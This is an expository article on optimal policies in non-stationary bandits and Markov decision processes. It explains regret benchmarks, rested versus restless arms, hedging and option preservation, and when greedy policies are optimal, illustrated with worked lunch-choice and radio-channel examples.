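# Optimal behavior in non-stationary bandits and Markov decision processes

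## Bandits and decision processes that change over time

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser does not know. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), deciding which lever to pull next from what earlier pulls paid. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, each action also moves the chooser from one situation, or state, to another. In the textbook version of both models, the payoffs are random but their odds stay fixed. When the odds change, the question is whether a good policy follows whatever is best at the moment or gives up some reward to guard against what may come.

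Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933 for drug testing, and Robbins gave it a general form in 1952. Researchers have since applied it to web recommendation, pricing and the routing of data packets. In most of these uses, assuming fixed odds is convenient but inaccurate, because tastes, demand and traffic change.

### The two models

An office worker who buys lunch every working day, either at the canteen or at a café across the street, faces a bandit with two arms. In general there are $K$ arms and a horizon of $T$ rounds. If she pulls arm $k$ in round $t$, she receives a random reward $X_t^k$ between 0 and 1 (how much she enjoyed the meal), with mean $\mu_t^k$. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) use this setup in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, with the usual feedback rule that the decision maker sees only the reward of the arm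 she pulled. When the office worker eats at the canteen, she learns nothing about what the café served that day. Her choice therefore determines both her reward and what she learns, and the arm with the highest mean reward need not be the most informative.

A policy is a rule for making the next choice based only on the history so far (past choices and their rewards) and possibly some randomness.

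To turn the bandit into an MDP, suppose that the canteen serves only people with a meal card, and that anyone who hands the card in can never get another. There are now two states, "card" and "no card", and handing in the card moves her from the first to the second. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives a general model. At each step $t$, the decision-maker observes the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ available in that state. She then receives a reward with mean $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state with probabilities $p_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$. The process is non-stationary because $r_t$ and $p_t$ can change with $t$. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

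Many MDP studies also shrink future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of being in state $s$ at time $t$ under policy $\pi$ is then

$$V_t^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t+\gamma R_{t+1}+\gamma^2 R_{t+2}+\cdots\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the expected reward for the state and action at step $i$, and the average runs over the paths that the policy can take from $s$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a good lunch ten days from now counts for about 0.35 of the same lunch today. Bandit studies with a finite horizon mostly just add the rewards up.

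Adding time to the state turns a non-stationary MDP into an ordinary one. However, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) point out in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learner cannot explore along the time axis as it can explore places. It can return to an earlier time only if the whole process runs again from the start.

### How the odds change

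Under gradual drift, the mean rewards change a little at a time, as when the café's portions shrink month by month. Under abrupt switching, they stay constant for a while and then jump, as when the café hires a new cook. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, define the switching case (also known as piecewise stationary) by a list of unknown change-points between which every reward distribution stays the same. Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit the speed of drift by requiring that the rewards at two dates differ by at most a constant times the time between them, with a similar limit on the transition probabilities. Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total amount of change, which allows both drift and switching.

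*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes two toy models in which an arm's mean reward changes over time. In the switching model, the mean is redrawn at random with probability $q$ at each step and otherwise stays the same. In the smooth model, each new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and fresh noise.

It also matters whether past conditions return. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of decision models that adapt from their interaction history without retraining, treats recurring modes and one-way degradation as different problems, because an old observation can become useful again when modes recur. For example, remembering past meals helps a diner when a café alternates between two cooks, but not when the café is in steady decline.

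Changes, whether drifting or switching, can also be classified by their cause. A restless arm changes with time, whether or not anyone pulls it, while a rested arm changes only when pulled. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) writes an arm's mean as $\mu_k(n)$, where $n$ is the current round $t$ for a restless arm and the number of pulls of that arm so far for a rested one. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. A listener grows bored with a genre the more often a service recommends it, which is rested, and content goes out of date on its own, which is restless.

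The meaning of "restless" has shifted over time. In 1974, Gittins and Jones studied arms that change only when chosen. Whittle introduced the term "restless bandits" in 1988 for arms whose states all keep changing by a random process that the chooser knows. Tekin and Liu's *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) also studies arms with changing states, but its player has to learn instead of knowing the process in advance. A rested arm's state changes only when the arm is played. According to *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022), the looser usage, in which an arm is restless if its payoff changes with time, is more recent. Some arms fit neither term well because their payoff depends on how long ago they were last pulled, as when lasagne becomes appealing again after a two-week break. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) lists these as a separate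 stream of work.

### Measuring the loss and the change

Regret is the reward a policy misses relative to some benchmark, and the choice of benchmark does a lot of work. Static regret compares the policy with the best single arm, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout:

$$R^{\text{static}}_T=\max_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^k-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\pi_t}\right].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the arm that the policy pulls in round $t$. Dynamic regret compares it with a benchmark that may switch to the best arm in every round:

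$$R^{\text{dyn}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\mu_t^k-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\pi_t}\right].$$

The two formulas differ only in where the maximum stands. (For MDPs the dynamic benchmark needs more care, since today's best action depends on the state that earlier actions led to.)

Two further quantities describe the environment and do not depend on the policy. The variation budget $V$ is an upper limit on the total movement of the means,

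$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\right|\le V,$$

and the number of changes $S$ counts the rounds at which any mean moved at all:

$$S=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\mu_t\neq\mu_{t-1}\},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the whole list of means in round $t$. Some papers count the constant stretches between changes, which gives $S+1$. For MDPs, Cheung and colleagues use two variation budgets, one for the rewards and one for the transition probabilities, and take the largest movement over all pairs of state and action at each step.

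In this example of ten lunches, the diner starts at the canteen and tries the café on day 2, but finds it poor. She tries it again on day 7, likes it, and stays until it disappoints her on day 9.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen, mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Café, mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
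| Her choice | canteen | café | canteen | canteen | canteen | canteen | café | café | café | canteen |
| Loss against the better place | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest move since the day before | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Her choices earn 5.7 in expectation. Choosing the better place each day would have earned 6.4, so her dynamic regret is 0.7, which is also the sum of the losses in the table. The best fixed choice is the canteen every day, which earns 5.5 (the café every day earns 4.7), so her static regret is $5.5-5.7=-0.2$. Static regret can be negative because a policy that switches can beat every fixed policy. A colleague who always chooses the canteen has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 0.9, all from the three days when the café was better. Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion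 to the horizon, so a small static regret does not guarantee a small dynamic regret when rewards change over time.

The total movement is $0.5+0.4=0.9$, so this table fits any budget $V$ of at least 0.9, and $S=2$. The canteen's small decline on day 6 adds nothing to either figure, because the café moved further on the same day. If the café had instead climbed from 0.3 to 0.8 by 0.1 a day over days 2 to 6, the total movement would still be 0.9 but $S$ would be 6. $V$ therefore suits drift better than $S$, which counts every small step as a change and is better suited to switching.

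One weakness of dynamic regret is that a large value may reflect either a poor policy or a benchmark with information that no policy could have. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second case with a two-armed bandit. One arm always has mean 0.8, and the other has mean 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin flip each round. A benchmark that sees the coin earns 0.9 a round on average. No policy can average more than 0.8 without seeing it, so even the best policy incurs an average dynamic regret of 0.1 a round indefinitely. It is also unclear whether this bandit changes over time, since the second arm can equally well be described as a coin flip with a fixed mean of 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore define a bandit as stationary if the distribution of rewards from any sequence of pulls does not depend on when the pulls happen. This definition relies only on what the chooser can experience, and it classifies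 the coin-flip bandit as stationary.

### Tracking and hedging

Tracking means choosing what is best under the current payoffs and dynamics, or under the best available estimate of them. In a bandit, a tracker that knows the mean rewards follows the greedy (or myopic) policy, which takes the arm with the highest expected reward right now. In an MDP, tracking can involve planning far ahead, because actions have later consequences. For example, Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe an agent that receives a snapshot of the current dynamics and computes the best long-run plan on the assumption that they will never change.

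Hedging means giving up present reward to protect against a possible change, though the literature does not use the term consistently. *Hedging the Drift* (2019), a paper on learning to optimize under non-stationarity, uses it in the title, while other papers describe hedges under other names. An agent might give up reward for at least three distinct benefits, and arguments that support seeking one often fail for another.

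Monitoring means giving up some reward for information. The diner lost 0.3 by having lunch at the café on day 2 and learned nothing new, but the same kind of trial on day 7 revealed the new cook. Ordinary exploration can taper off once the chooser knows the arms well enough, but monitoring has to continue for as long as a neglected arm might improve. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, observes that even when rewards have no noise, an inferior arm can become the best one without any change in the reward of the arm in current use. Gerogiannis and colleagues schedule monitoring as "forced exploration". With two arms to watch and an exploration frequency of 0.1, their scheme runs in cycles of 20 rounds, with one forced pull of each arm and 18 rounds of an ordinary bandit algorithm.

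Worst-case planning protects against the least favorable change that the planner allows for. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of ways in which the world might develop and $Q_m(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$ under development $m$, the planner picks the action with the largest $\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}Q_m(s,a)$. For example, a diner with a one o'clock meeting might choose the canteen over a café with a short queue, because the queue could double before she reaches the till. Lecarpentier and Rachelson use a grid with a goal on each side of the start and holes that end the run with a penalty. Every move works as intended at first, but the way to either goal may become slippery with time. The snapshot planner, which assumes that current conditions will last, heads for the nearer goal on the right. The worst-case planner heads left, because a slippery right-hand route would be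 more dangerous than a slippery left-hand one. How much this caution helps or hurts depends on which side becomes slippery and on how broad a range of developments $\mathcal{M}$ includes.

Option preservation means giving up some reward to keep an option available. Suppose that from day 6 on, keeping the meal card reduces the diner's reward by 0.02 a day. The café is now much better than the canteen, so a tracker who assumes that day's menus are permanent hands the card in. On day 9 the café drops to 0.4, and she can no longer get the canteen's 0.5. Keeping the card over days 6 to 10 would have reduced her reward by 0.10 but added 0.20 over the last two days. If the café had stayed at 0.8, she would have lost the 0.10 and gained nothing.

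One act can serve several of these purposes. Avoiding a hole is worst-case planning, and it also keeps every later move available. But these reasons don't always occur together. A diner who thinks the café has an even chance of slipping back may keep her card simply because of the expected reward, without giving the worst case special weight or wanting to learn anything.

### What a choice can close off

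In an ordinary restless bandit, the chooser's actions don't affect which arms are available or how their payoffs change. When the diner eats at the canteen, she misses one café lunch and whatever it would have taught her, but she doesn't change tomorrow's menus. Beyond that day's lunch, her choices affect only what she knows, so the greedy policy is optimal for someone who already knows all the means. She never needs to choose an arm to keep it available, but monitoring can still be worthwhile because her choices determine what she learns.

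In an MDP, an action can make some states unreachable. Cheung and colleagues distinguish "exogeneity", where rewards and transition probabilities change over time regardless of the policy, from "endogeneity", where the policy's own actions influence the state and therefore everything that follows. Restless non-stationary bandits have only exogeneity. Rested bandits lie somewhere between these and MDPs, because every arm remains available but each pull changes that arm's future rewards.

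How far an MDP allows a chooser to retrace her steps has a standard measure, the diameter. For each ordered pair of states, take the expected number of steps from one to the other under the policy that makes the trip fastest; the diameter is the largest of these numbers,

$$D=\max_{s,s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

No policy leads from "no card" back to "card", so the lunch problem with the meal card has an infinite diameter. Cheung and colleagues assume a finite diameter at every time step. Learners need some such assumption because otherwise one early mistake could reduce their reward for the rest of the horizon. But the assumption excludes problems with irreversible choices, such as handing in the card.

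## Optimal policies when every future payoff is known

An agent that knows every arm's expected payoff in every future round, after any number of pulls, has nothing to learn and no unforeseen changes to monitor for or guard against. It therefore has reason to pass up the highest current payoff only if its own pulls affect the payoffs it can collect later. Whether they do depends on what makes the payoffs change.

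### Arms that change with time

In a restless bandit, the mean $\mu_t^k$ is the same whatever the agent pulled before round $t$. For any policy $\pi$, then,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\pi_t}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\mu_t^k,$$

because each term on the left is one of the numbers whose maximum stands on the right. The greedy policy picks the maximizing arm in every round, so it reaches the right-hand side, and no policy can do better.

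It makes no difference to the proof whether the means drift, jump or go round in a cycle. Discounting doesn't matter either, since the inequality holds round by round. Seznec and colleagues accordingly state the result for any restless bandit whose payoffs are a fixed function of time. The greedy policy also uses only the current means, so knowledge of the future is worth nothing here. A diner who hears each morning how good today's two menus are will eat as well as one who has the menus for the whole year. (She does need to hear about both places. The argument breaks down when arms have random hidden states that the agent can observe only by pulling.)

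### Arms that change with use

Platforms that hand out small online tasks can see payoffs move in either direction. Heidari, Kearns and Roth, in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, give the example of workers who get better at picking out neurons in brain images, and of workers whose performance declines as they transcribe one license plate after another. Each worker is a rested arm. Write $f_k(n)$ for the payoff from worker $k$'s $n$th task. If she gets $N_k$ of the $T$ tasks, the total payoff is

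$$\sum_k\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}f_k(n),\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_k N_k=T.$$

Heidari and colleagues point out that the order of the tasks no longer matters. The agent only has to decide how many tasks to give each worker.

When payoffs fall with use, the greedy policy is again optimal, a result that Seznec and colleagues credit to Heidari and colleagues. Suppose that worker A's successive tasks pay 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that worker B's pay 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that there are four tasks to assign. Any policy collects four of these eight payoffs, so it cannot beat the sum of the four largest. Because each worker's payoffs fall, the largest one not yet collected is always the next payoff from A or B, and the greedy policy takes it. It collects 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, totaling 3.0, while worker A alone would yield 1.9 and worker B alone 1.8. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) contrasts this with the stationary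 bandit, where the best policy stays with one arm.

When payoffs rise with use, the best policy stays with one arm. Heidari and colleagues prove this by swapping tasks between workers, who represent the arms. Suppose a schedule uses workers A and B, and A's last task pays at least as much as B's last task. None of B's tasks paid more than her last one. If A takes over B's tasks after finishing her own, each will pay at least as much as A's last task did, so the total can't go down. Repeating the swap leaves one worker with every task. The best choice is the worker with the largest sum $f_k(1)+\dots+f_k(T)$, and *Stochastic Rising Bandits* notes that this holds even if the gains from practice don't shrink over time.

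Suppose that, over 100 rounds, an experienced worker delivers 0.5 on every task and a trainee delivers $\min(1,n/50)$ on her $n$th. In round 1, the greedy policy picks the experienced worker, because 0.5 exceeds 0.02. The trainee therefore gets no practice, so the policy makes the same choice in every later round and earns 50 in total. Giving every task to the trainee earns 25.5 over the first 50 rounds and 50 over the rest, or 75.5 in total. While she is learning, her first 24 tasks deliver a total of 6 less than the experienced worker would have.

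Whether the trainee's low early payoffs are worth accepting depends on the horizon. With 30 rounds, the trainee would earn 9.3 against the experienced worker's 15, and their totals become equal only at 49 rounds. Splitting the 100 tasks evenly between them also does badly, earning 50.5, hardly more than the greedy policy. Amichay and Mansour (2025) make the same point in *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* with two identical arms whose payoffs rise linearly. Splitting pulls evenly between these arms can reduce the total payoff by an amount proportional to the horizon, whereas in a stationary bandit the split wouldn't matter.

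Suppose instead that the trainee improves by attending a course, at the same speed whether or not she gets any tasks. Her payoff is then $\min(1,t/50)$ in round $t$, which makes her a restless arm. The greedy policy uses the experienced worker for 24 rounds, switches to the trainee, and earns 81.5, which beats committing to her from the start. The trainee's learning curve is identical in the two versions, so an agent can't tell from the curve alone which policy to follow; it also has to know whether she improves with practice or with time.

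With rested arms, comparing each choice with the best payoff on offer in that round can understate a policy's loss. In the version where the trainee learns by practice, the greedy policy has zero loss by this measure, since 0.5 is greater than 0.02 in every round, yet it earns 25.5 less than it could have. Heidari and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best policy followed from the beginning, with the payoffs that policy would itself have brought about. This is called policy regret, and it is what "regret" means in the rest of this section. For restless arms, it is the same as dynamic regret.

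### One arm that keeps and one that expires

When payoffs fall, the greedy policy is optimal if every arm is restless or if every arm is rested. Seznec and colleagues show that it can be suboptimal when a problem has one arm of each kind.

Suppose a diner has 100 working days and a book of 50 café vouchers with no expiry date. A café lunch is worth 1 to her while the vouchers last and 0 afterwards. A canteen lunch is worth 0.5, but the canteen closes for good after day 50. The café is a rested arm and the canteen is a restless one. The greedy policy uses the vouchers first, because 1 is more than 0.5. From day 51 she has no vouchers and the canteen is closed, so her total stays at 50. If she instead eats at the canteen for the first 50 days and uses the vouchers for the last 50, she earns $25+50=75$.

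This is option preservation without any uncertainty. She accepts 0.5 less on each of the first 50 days because she can still use the vouchers after the canteen closes. This is worthwhile only if she has enough days left to use the vouchers she saved. With a horizon of 50 days, she should use a voucher every day. With 70 days, she has 20 more days than vouchers, so she should have 20 canteen lunches before it closes and use vouchers on the other 50 days, for a total payoff of 60.

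Seznec and colleagues state a general version with the same proportions. For any horizon $T$, there is a problem with one rested and one restless arm in which the greedy policy loses at least $T/4$ (rounded down), even though it is given every current payoff exactly. The payoffs in this problem lie between 0 and 1 and never rise, and each arm's payoff drops at most once.

### Agents that have to learn the payoffs

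The optimal plan for the vouchers relies on knowing that the book will run out. Suppose instead that the café might renew the book once the diner has used all 50 vouchers, and that she can find out only by using them. If the café does renew it, she should eat there every day and earn 100. The table gives her total for different numbers of canteen lunches in the first 50 days, assuming that she goes to the café from day 51 on.

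| Canteen lunches in the first 50 days | 0 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the vouchers run out | 50 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Total if the café renews them | 100 | 87.5 | 75 |
| Larger of the two losses | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

She can't have used up 50 vouchers before the end of day 50, and by then the canteen has closed, so her plan for the first 50 days must be the same in both cases. With $x$ canteen lunches, she loses $(50-x)/2$ if the vouchers run out and $x/2$ if they don't. The two losses add up to 25, so one of them is at least 12.5, or $T/8$. Seznec and colleagues prove this bound (again rounded down) for every learning policy, including randomized ones. More careful statistics would not help, because the example has no noise and the information arrives too late for her to use.

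The table also shows that two cautious planners can choose differently. One who maximizes the worst-case total eats at the canteen for all 50 days and is sure of 75, while one who minimizes the largest possible regret splits the days evenly.

This difficulty disappears when the falling arms are all rested or all restless. Seznec and colleagues give one learning rule, RAW-UCB, that works in both settings without being told which one it faces. For each arm, the rule looks at the last $h$ rewards, for every $h$ up to the number of pulls $N_k$ so far, and computes

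$$\min_{h\le N_k}\left[\hat\mu_k^h+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln t}{h}}\,\right],$$

where $\hat\mu_k^h$ is the average of those $h$ rewards, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how cautious the rule is. It then pulls the arm with the largest result. The square root is an allowance for bad luck in the sample, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. A long window has its own fault, since it includes old rewards from when the arm was better. But if payoffs never rise, old rewards can only make an arm look too good. Every window therefore gives a figure that the arm's next mean payoff will, with high probability, not exceed, and the rule can safely use the lowest one.

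Leaving out logarithmic factors, and with the noise held fixed, the regret of RAW-UCB grows at most like $\sqrt{KT}$ for rested arms. For restless arms, it grows like $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ with $S$ changes, or like $(VKT^2)^{1/3}$ with a variation budget $V$, and the rule needs to know neither $S$ nor $V$ nor the horizon. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* had already reached $\sqrt{KT}$ for rested arms with a more complicated rule. This is also the best possible rate for a stationary bandit, so payoffs that fall with use make learning no harder in this sense. (Seznec and colleagues also tried RAW-UCB on logged clicks from Yahoo's front page.)

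RAW-UCB doesn't need to schedule any monitoring, because an arm that looked bad when last pulled can't have improved since. But when restless payoffs can rise, a policy that rarely pulls the worse of two arms while their payoffs are stationary will be slow to notice if that arm later improves for a while. According to a theorem that Seznec and colleagues quote, a policy with regret $R$ on some stationary two-armed bandit must, over a long enough horizon $T$, have regret of at least $T/(22R)$ on a version of that bandit with just two changes, a bound that rises as $R$ falls.

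Payoffs that rise with use are much harder to learn, because the agent has to predict how far an arm's payoff will rise before it has pulled the arm often enough to find out. Heidari and colleagues assume that the gains shrink with practice. Their algorithm pulls every remaining arm in turn and keeps two forecasts of each arm's total payoff over the whole horizon. The pessimistic forecast is the total if the arm stops improving now, and the optimistic one is the total if it keeps improving at its latest rate until its payoff per pull reaches 1. The algorithm drops an arm when its optimistic forecast falls below another arm's pessimistic one. In the example with the experienced worker and the trainee, each has to do 30 tasks before the algorithm can rule out the experienced worker. If the trainee then does the remaining 40 tasks, the total payoff is 60.5, compared with 75.5 for an agent that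 knew the payoffs from the start.

*Stochastic Rising Bandits* proves that, without the assumption of shrinking gains, any learner can lose an amount proportional to the horizon $T$. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, show that even with shrinking gains, every learner loses at least $T/64$ (rounded down) on some pair of arms. This is consistent with Heidari and colleagues' proof that their algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero, because they fix the learning curves and then lengthen the horizon, so any curve eventually levels off. Fiandri and colleagues allow a new pair of curves for each horizon, and these can look alike for a constant fraction of it. Their result is more relevant to an agent that has a deadline and doesn't know how long training takes.

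If the agent knows that every curve is a straight line, the worst case improves. Amichay and Mansour pull each of $K$ arms $2M$ times, fit a line to each, and commit to the arm with the best projected total. The trial pulls add about $KM$ to the regret. Extending a line to the horizon magnifies any error in its slope, which makes the projected total wrong by about $T^2/M^{3/2}$. These two terms are equal when $M$ is about $T^{4/5}K^{-2/5}$, which gives a regret of about $K^{3/5}T^{4/5}$. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With 100,000 rounds, $T^{4/5}$ is 10,000, whereas the $\sqrt{T}$ of a stationary bandit is about 316.

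### Arms that affect one another

Pulling one arm can also change the payoffs of other arms. For example, advertising one product may raise sales of products that go with it. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* represents this with a graph that has one node per arm. Pulling an arm moves it and every arm linked to it one step along their own payoff curves. If there are no links, all the arms are rested. If every arm is linked to every other, each pull moves all of them, so their payoffs change with time regardless of which arm is pulled, and the bandit is restless.

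The simplest graphs between these extremes split the arms into separate groups, with every pair of arms linked within a group and no links between groups. When payoffs fall, the greedy policy is still optimal on such a graph. When payoffs rise by smaller and smaller amounts, the best policy commits to one group and is greedy within it, treating the groups as rested arms and the arms in the chosen group as restless ones.

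Even when the agent knows every payoff curve and every link, computing the optimal policy for arbitrary graphs is NP-hard, whether payoffs rise or fall. A fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof for rising payoffs uses one of these problems, deciding whether a network contains $T$ nodes that are all linked to each other. It creates an arm for every pair of a node and a round, and links two arms if their nodes are linked. An arm for round $t$ reaches its full payoff only at its $t$th step. The agent can therefore collect the full payoff in every round only if each pull moves every arm it will pull later, which requires the chosen nodes to be all linked. An optimal policy would thus reveal whether the network contains $T$ such nodes.

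Unless the graph splits into separate, fully linked groups, there are falling payoffs for which any learner loses at least $T/12$, even without noise. The smallest case has three arms, with arm 1 linked to arms 2 and 3, which are not linked to each other. Over 100 rounds, let arms 2 and 3 each pay 2/3 for their first 50 steps and nothing afterwards. Arm 1 pays 1, either for its first 50 steps or forever. If arm 1 runs out, pulling it for 50 rounds earns 50 and also uses up the other two arms, while 50 pulls of arm 2 followed by 50 of arm 3 earn about 67. If arm 1 lasts, pulling it throughout earns 100. As with the vouchers, the agent finds out which case it is in only after round 50.

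### When to track, commit or save

For an agent that knows every payoff, tracking remains optimal when payoffs change only with time. It also remains optimal when payoffs fall with use, provided that all the arms are rested, because whatever the agent leaves for later will still be there. Committing to an arm is better when use improves it and enough rounds remain to make up for the lower payoffs of the early pulls. Saving a reward that will keep is better when another will expire and the agent would otherwise run out of the first before the end.

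These policies also differ in how much the agent must know. When the greedy policy is optimal, the agent needs only the payoff of each arm's next pull, so a mistaken forecast of later payoffs does no harm. To commit or save, the agent must forecast the payoff curves and the horizon, and a wrong forecast can substantially reduce the total payoff. For example, the diner loses 25 either by saving vouchers that the café would have renewed or by spending them all and then finding the canteen closed.

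## Restless bandits with randomly changing states

When arms change only with time, the greedy policy is optimal for an agent who is told every arm's current payoff before choosing. If each arm instead moves at random between hidden states, the agent can observe an arm's current state only by pulling it. She knows the transition probabilities, so she doesn't need to learn how the arms change, but her information about an arm goes out of date once she stops pulling it. She may therefore have a reason to monitor the arms.

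### A channel that is good or bad

Radio engineers have worked out a small version of this problem in detail. A user without a license looks for a channel that its license holder has left idle, and can check one of $N$ channels per time slot. If the channel is idle ("good"), she transmits and earns a reward of 1. If it is busy ("bad"), she does not transmit and earns nothing. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu, 2007) assumes that the channels switch between good and bad independently of each other, with the same transition probabilities, whether or not she checks them. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (Liu and Zhao, 2008) points out that the same model can describe a few drones tracking a larger number of targets.

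Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that a good channel stays good and $p_{01}$ the probability that a bad one turns good. The user's belief $b_t$ is the probability, given everything she has seen, that a channel is good in slot $t$. It is also her expected reward from pulling that channel. From one slot to the next it becomes

$$b_{t+1}=\begin{cases}p_{11}&\text{if she pulled the channel and it was good,}\\ p_{01}&\text{if she pulled it and it was bad,}\\ b_t\,p_{11}+(1-b_t)\,p_{01}&\text{if she did not pull it.}\end{cases}$$

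With $p_{11}=0.8$ and $p_{01}=0.2$, the last line is $0.2+0.6\,b_t$. If she has just seen that a channel is bad, her belief that it will be good in the next slot is 0.2. If she doesn't observe it again, her belief rises to 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, approaching 0.5 without reaching it. For a channel she has just seen to be good, her belief starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.68 and 0.608, also toward 0.5. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40% per slot, so a result from ten slots ago has almost no effect on her current belief.

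The greedy policy chooses the channel with the highest belief. Zhao and colleagues show that this reduces to a simple rule when $p_{11}\ge p_{01}$, meaning that a channel's state is positively correlated from one slot to the next. Once the user has visited every channel, she stays on a channel while it is good and, after a bad result, moves to the channel she has left alone longest. The rule works because a channel just seen good has the highest possible belief and a channel just seen bad has the lowest. The channels she isn't watching keep their order, so after a bad result the one she left earliest has the highest belief.

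She can follow this rule without knowing either probability if she knows which is larger. The rule therefore keeps working when the probabilities drift, as long as their order doesn't change.

The rule also earns more than staying on one channel. With enough channels, the next in the queue has always recovered to about 0.5. Each visit then lasts 3.5 slots on average and earns 2.5, or 0.714 per slot, while a user who never leaves her first channel averages 0.5 per slot. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best achievable average approaches its limit geometrically as $N$ grows, so additional channels soon add little.

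### Why greed works for identical channels

The greedy user never gives up expected reward to find something out, so one might expect a more inquisitive policy to beat her. Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, prove that none does. With identical, independent, positively correlated channels, the greedy policy is optimal for any number of channels and any finite horizon, with or without discounting. It is also optimal over an infinite horizon, for discounted and for average reward. (Zhao and colleagues had proved the case of two channels and conjectured the rest.)

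An example with two channels and two slots shows why exploration gains so little. Suppose the user believes the channels are good with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. If she pulls the first channel and then chooses greedily, her expected reward is 0.8 in the first slot and 0.74 in the second. If she starts with the other channel, about which she knows less, her expected reward is 0.5 in the first slot and again 0.74 in the second. The second-slot reward is the same because, whichever channel she tries first, her second pull goes to a channel that was good in the first slot if either of them was. Starting with the less certain channel therefore lowers her expected total reward by 0.3.

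For the general theorem, Ahmad and colleagues work backward from the last slot, where the greedy choice is obviously best. If the greedy rule is optimal from slot $t+1$ on, then at slot $t$ they only need to compare it with pulling a less promising channel once and then returning to the greedy rule. They arrange the channels in a queue and show that moving the better of two neighbors forward never lowers the expected total reward. The difficult case is the pair at the front. Since the expected total is linear in each belief, it is enough to compare a channel that is certainly good with one that is certainly bad. Pulling the good channel earns 1, while pulling the bad one earns nothing but sends it to the back of the queue, where it reduces later rewards less.

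It remains to show that this better queue is worth at most 1. One more induction step reduces this to comparing two users who go round the same circle of channels and meet the same good and bad slots, one starting a place behind the other. Each moves on only after a bad result. The user behind catches up when she has had exactly one more bad result than the other, and from then on the two do the same thing. Until then she has had no more bad results than the user ahead, so she can never be more than one reward behind. If the user ahead gains a whole lap instead, it is because the user ahead has had more bad results. An agent who gives up a guaranteed reward of 1 for a better position therefore gains at most 1 in return.

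### Where the greedy policy fails

The argument relies on positive correlation. If $p_{11}<p_{01}$, a channel is less likely to be good after a good slot than after a bad one, and the order of the unwatched channels reverses in every slot. The greedy user then stays on a channel after a bad result and leaves after a good one. Ahmad and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is still optimal with up to three channels, and with any number of channels if the discount factor is at most 1/2.

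The greedy policy can fail with four channels. Ahmad and colleagues give a counterexample with $p_{11}=0.1$, $p_{01}=0.9$, four slots left and beliefs of 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The greedy policy earns 2.401863 in expectation, while pulling the 0.98 channel first and being greedy afterwards earns 2.402968. The user gives up 0.01 in the first slot and gets about 0.011 back later, so monitoring yields a small net gain. The starting beliefs are artificial, because one update under these probabilities would put every belief between 0.1 and 0.9. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the greedy policy can fail when all the channels start at their long-run probability of being good. According to Zhao and colleagues, the known failures occur when $p_{01}-p_{11}$ is close to 1, and the losses are minimal and tend to shrink as the horizon grows.

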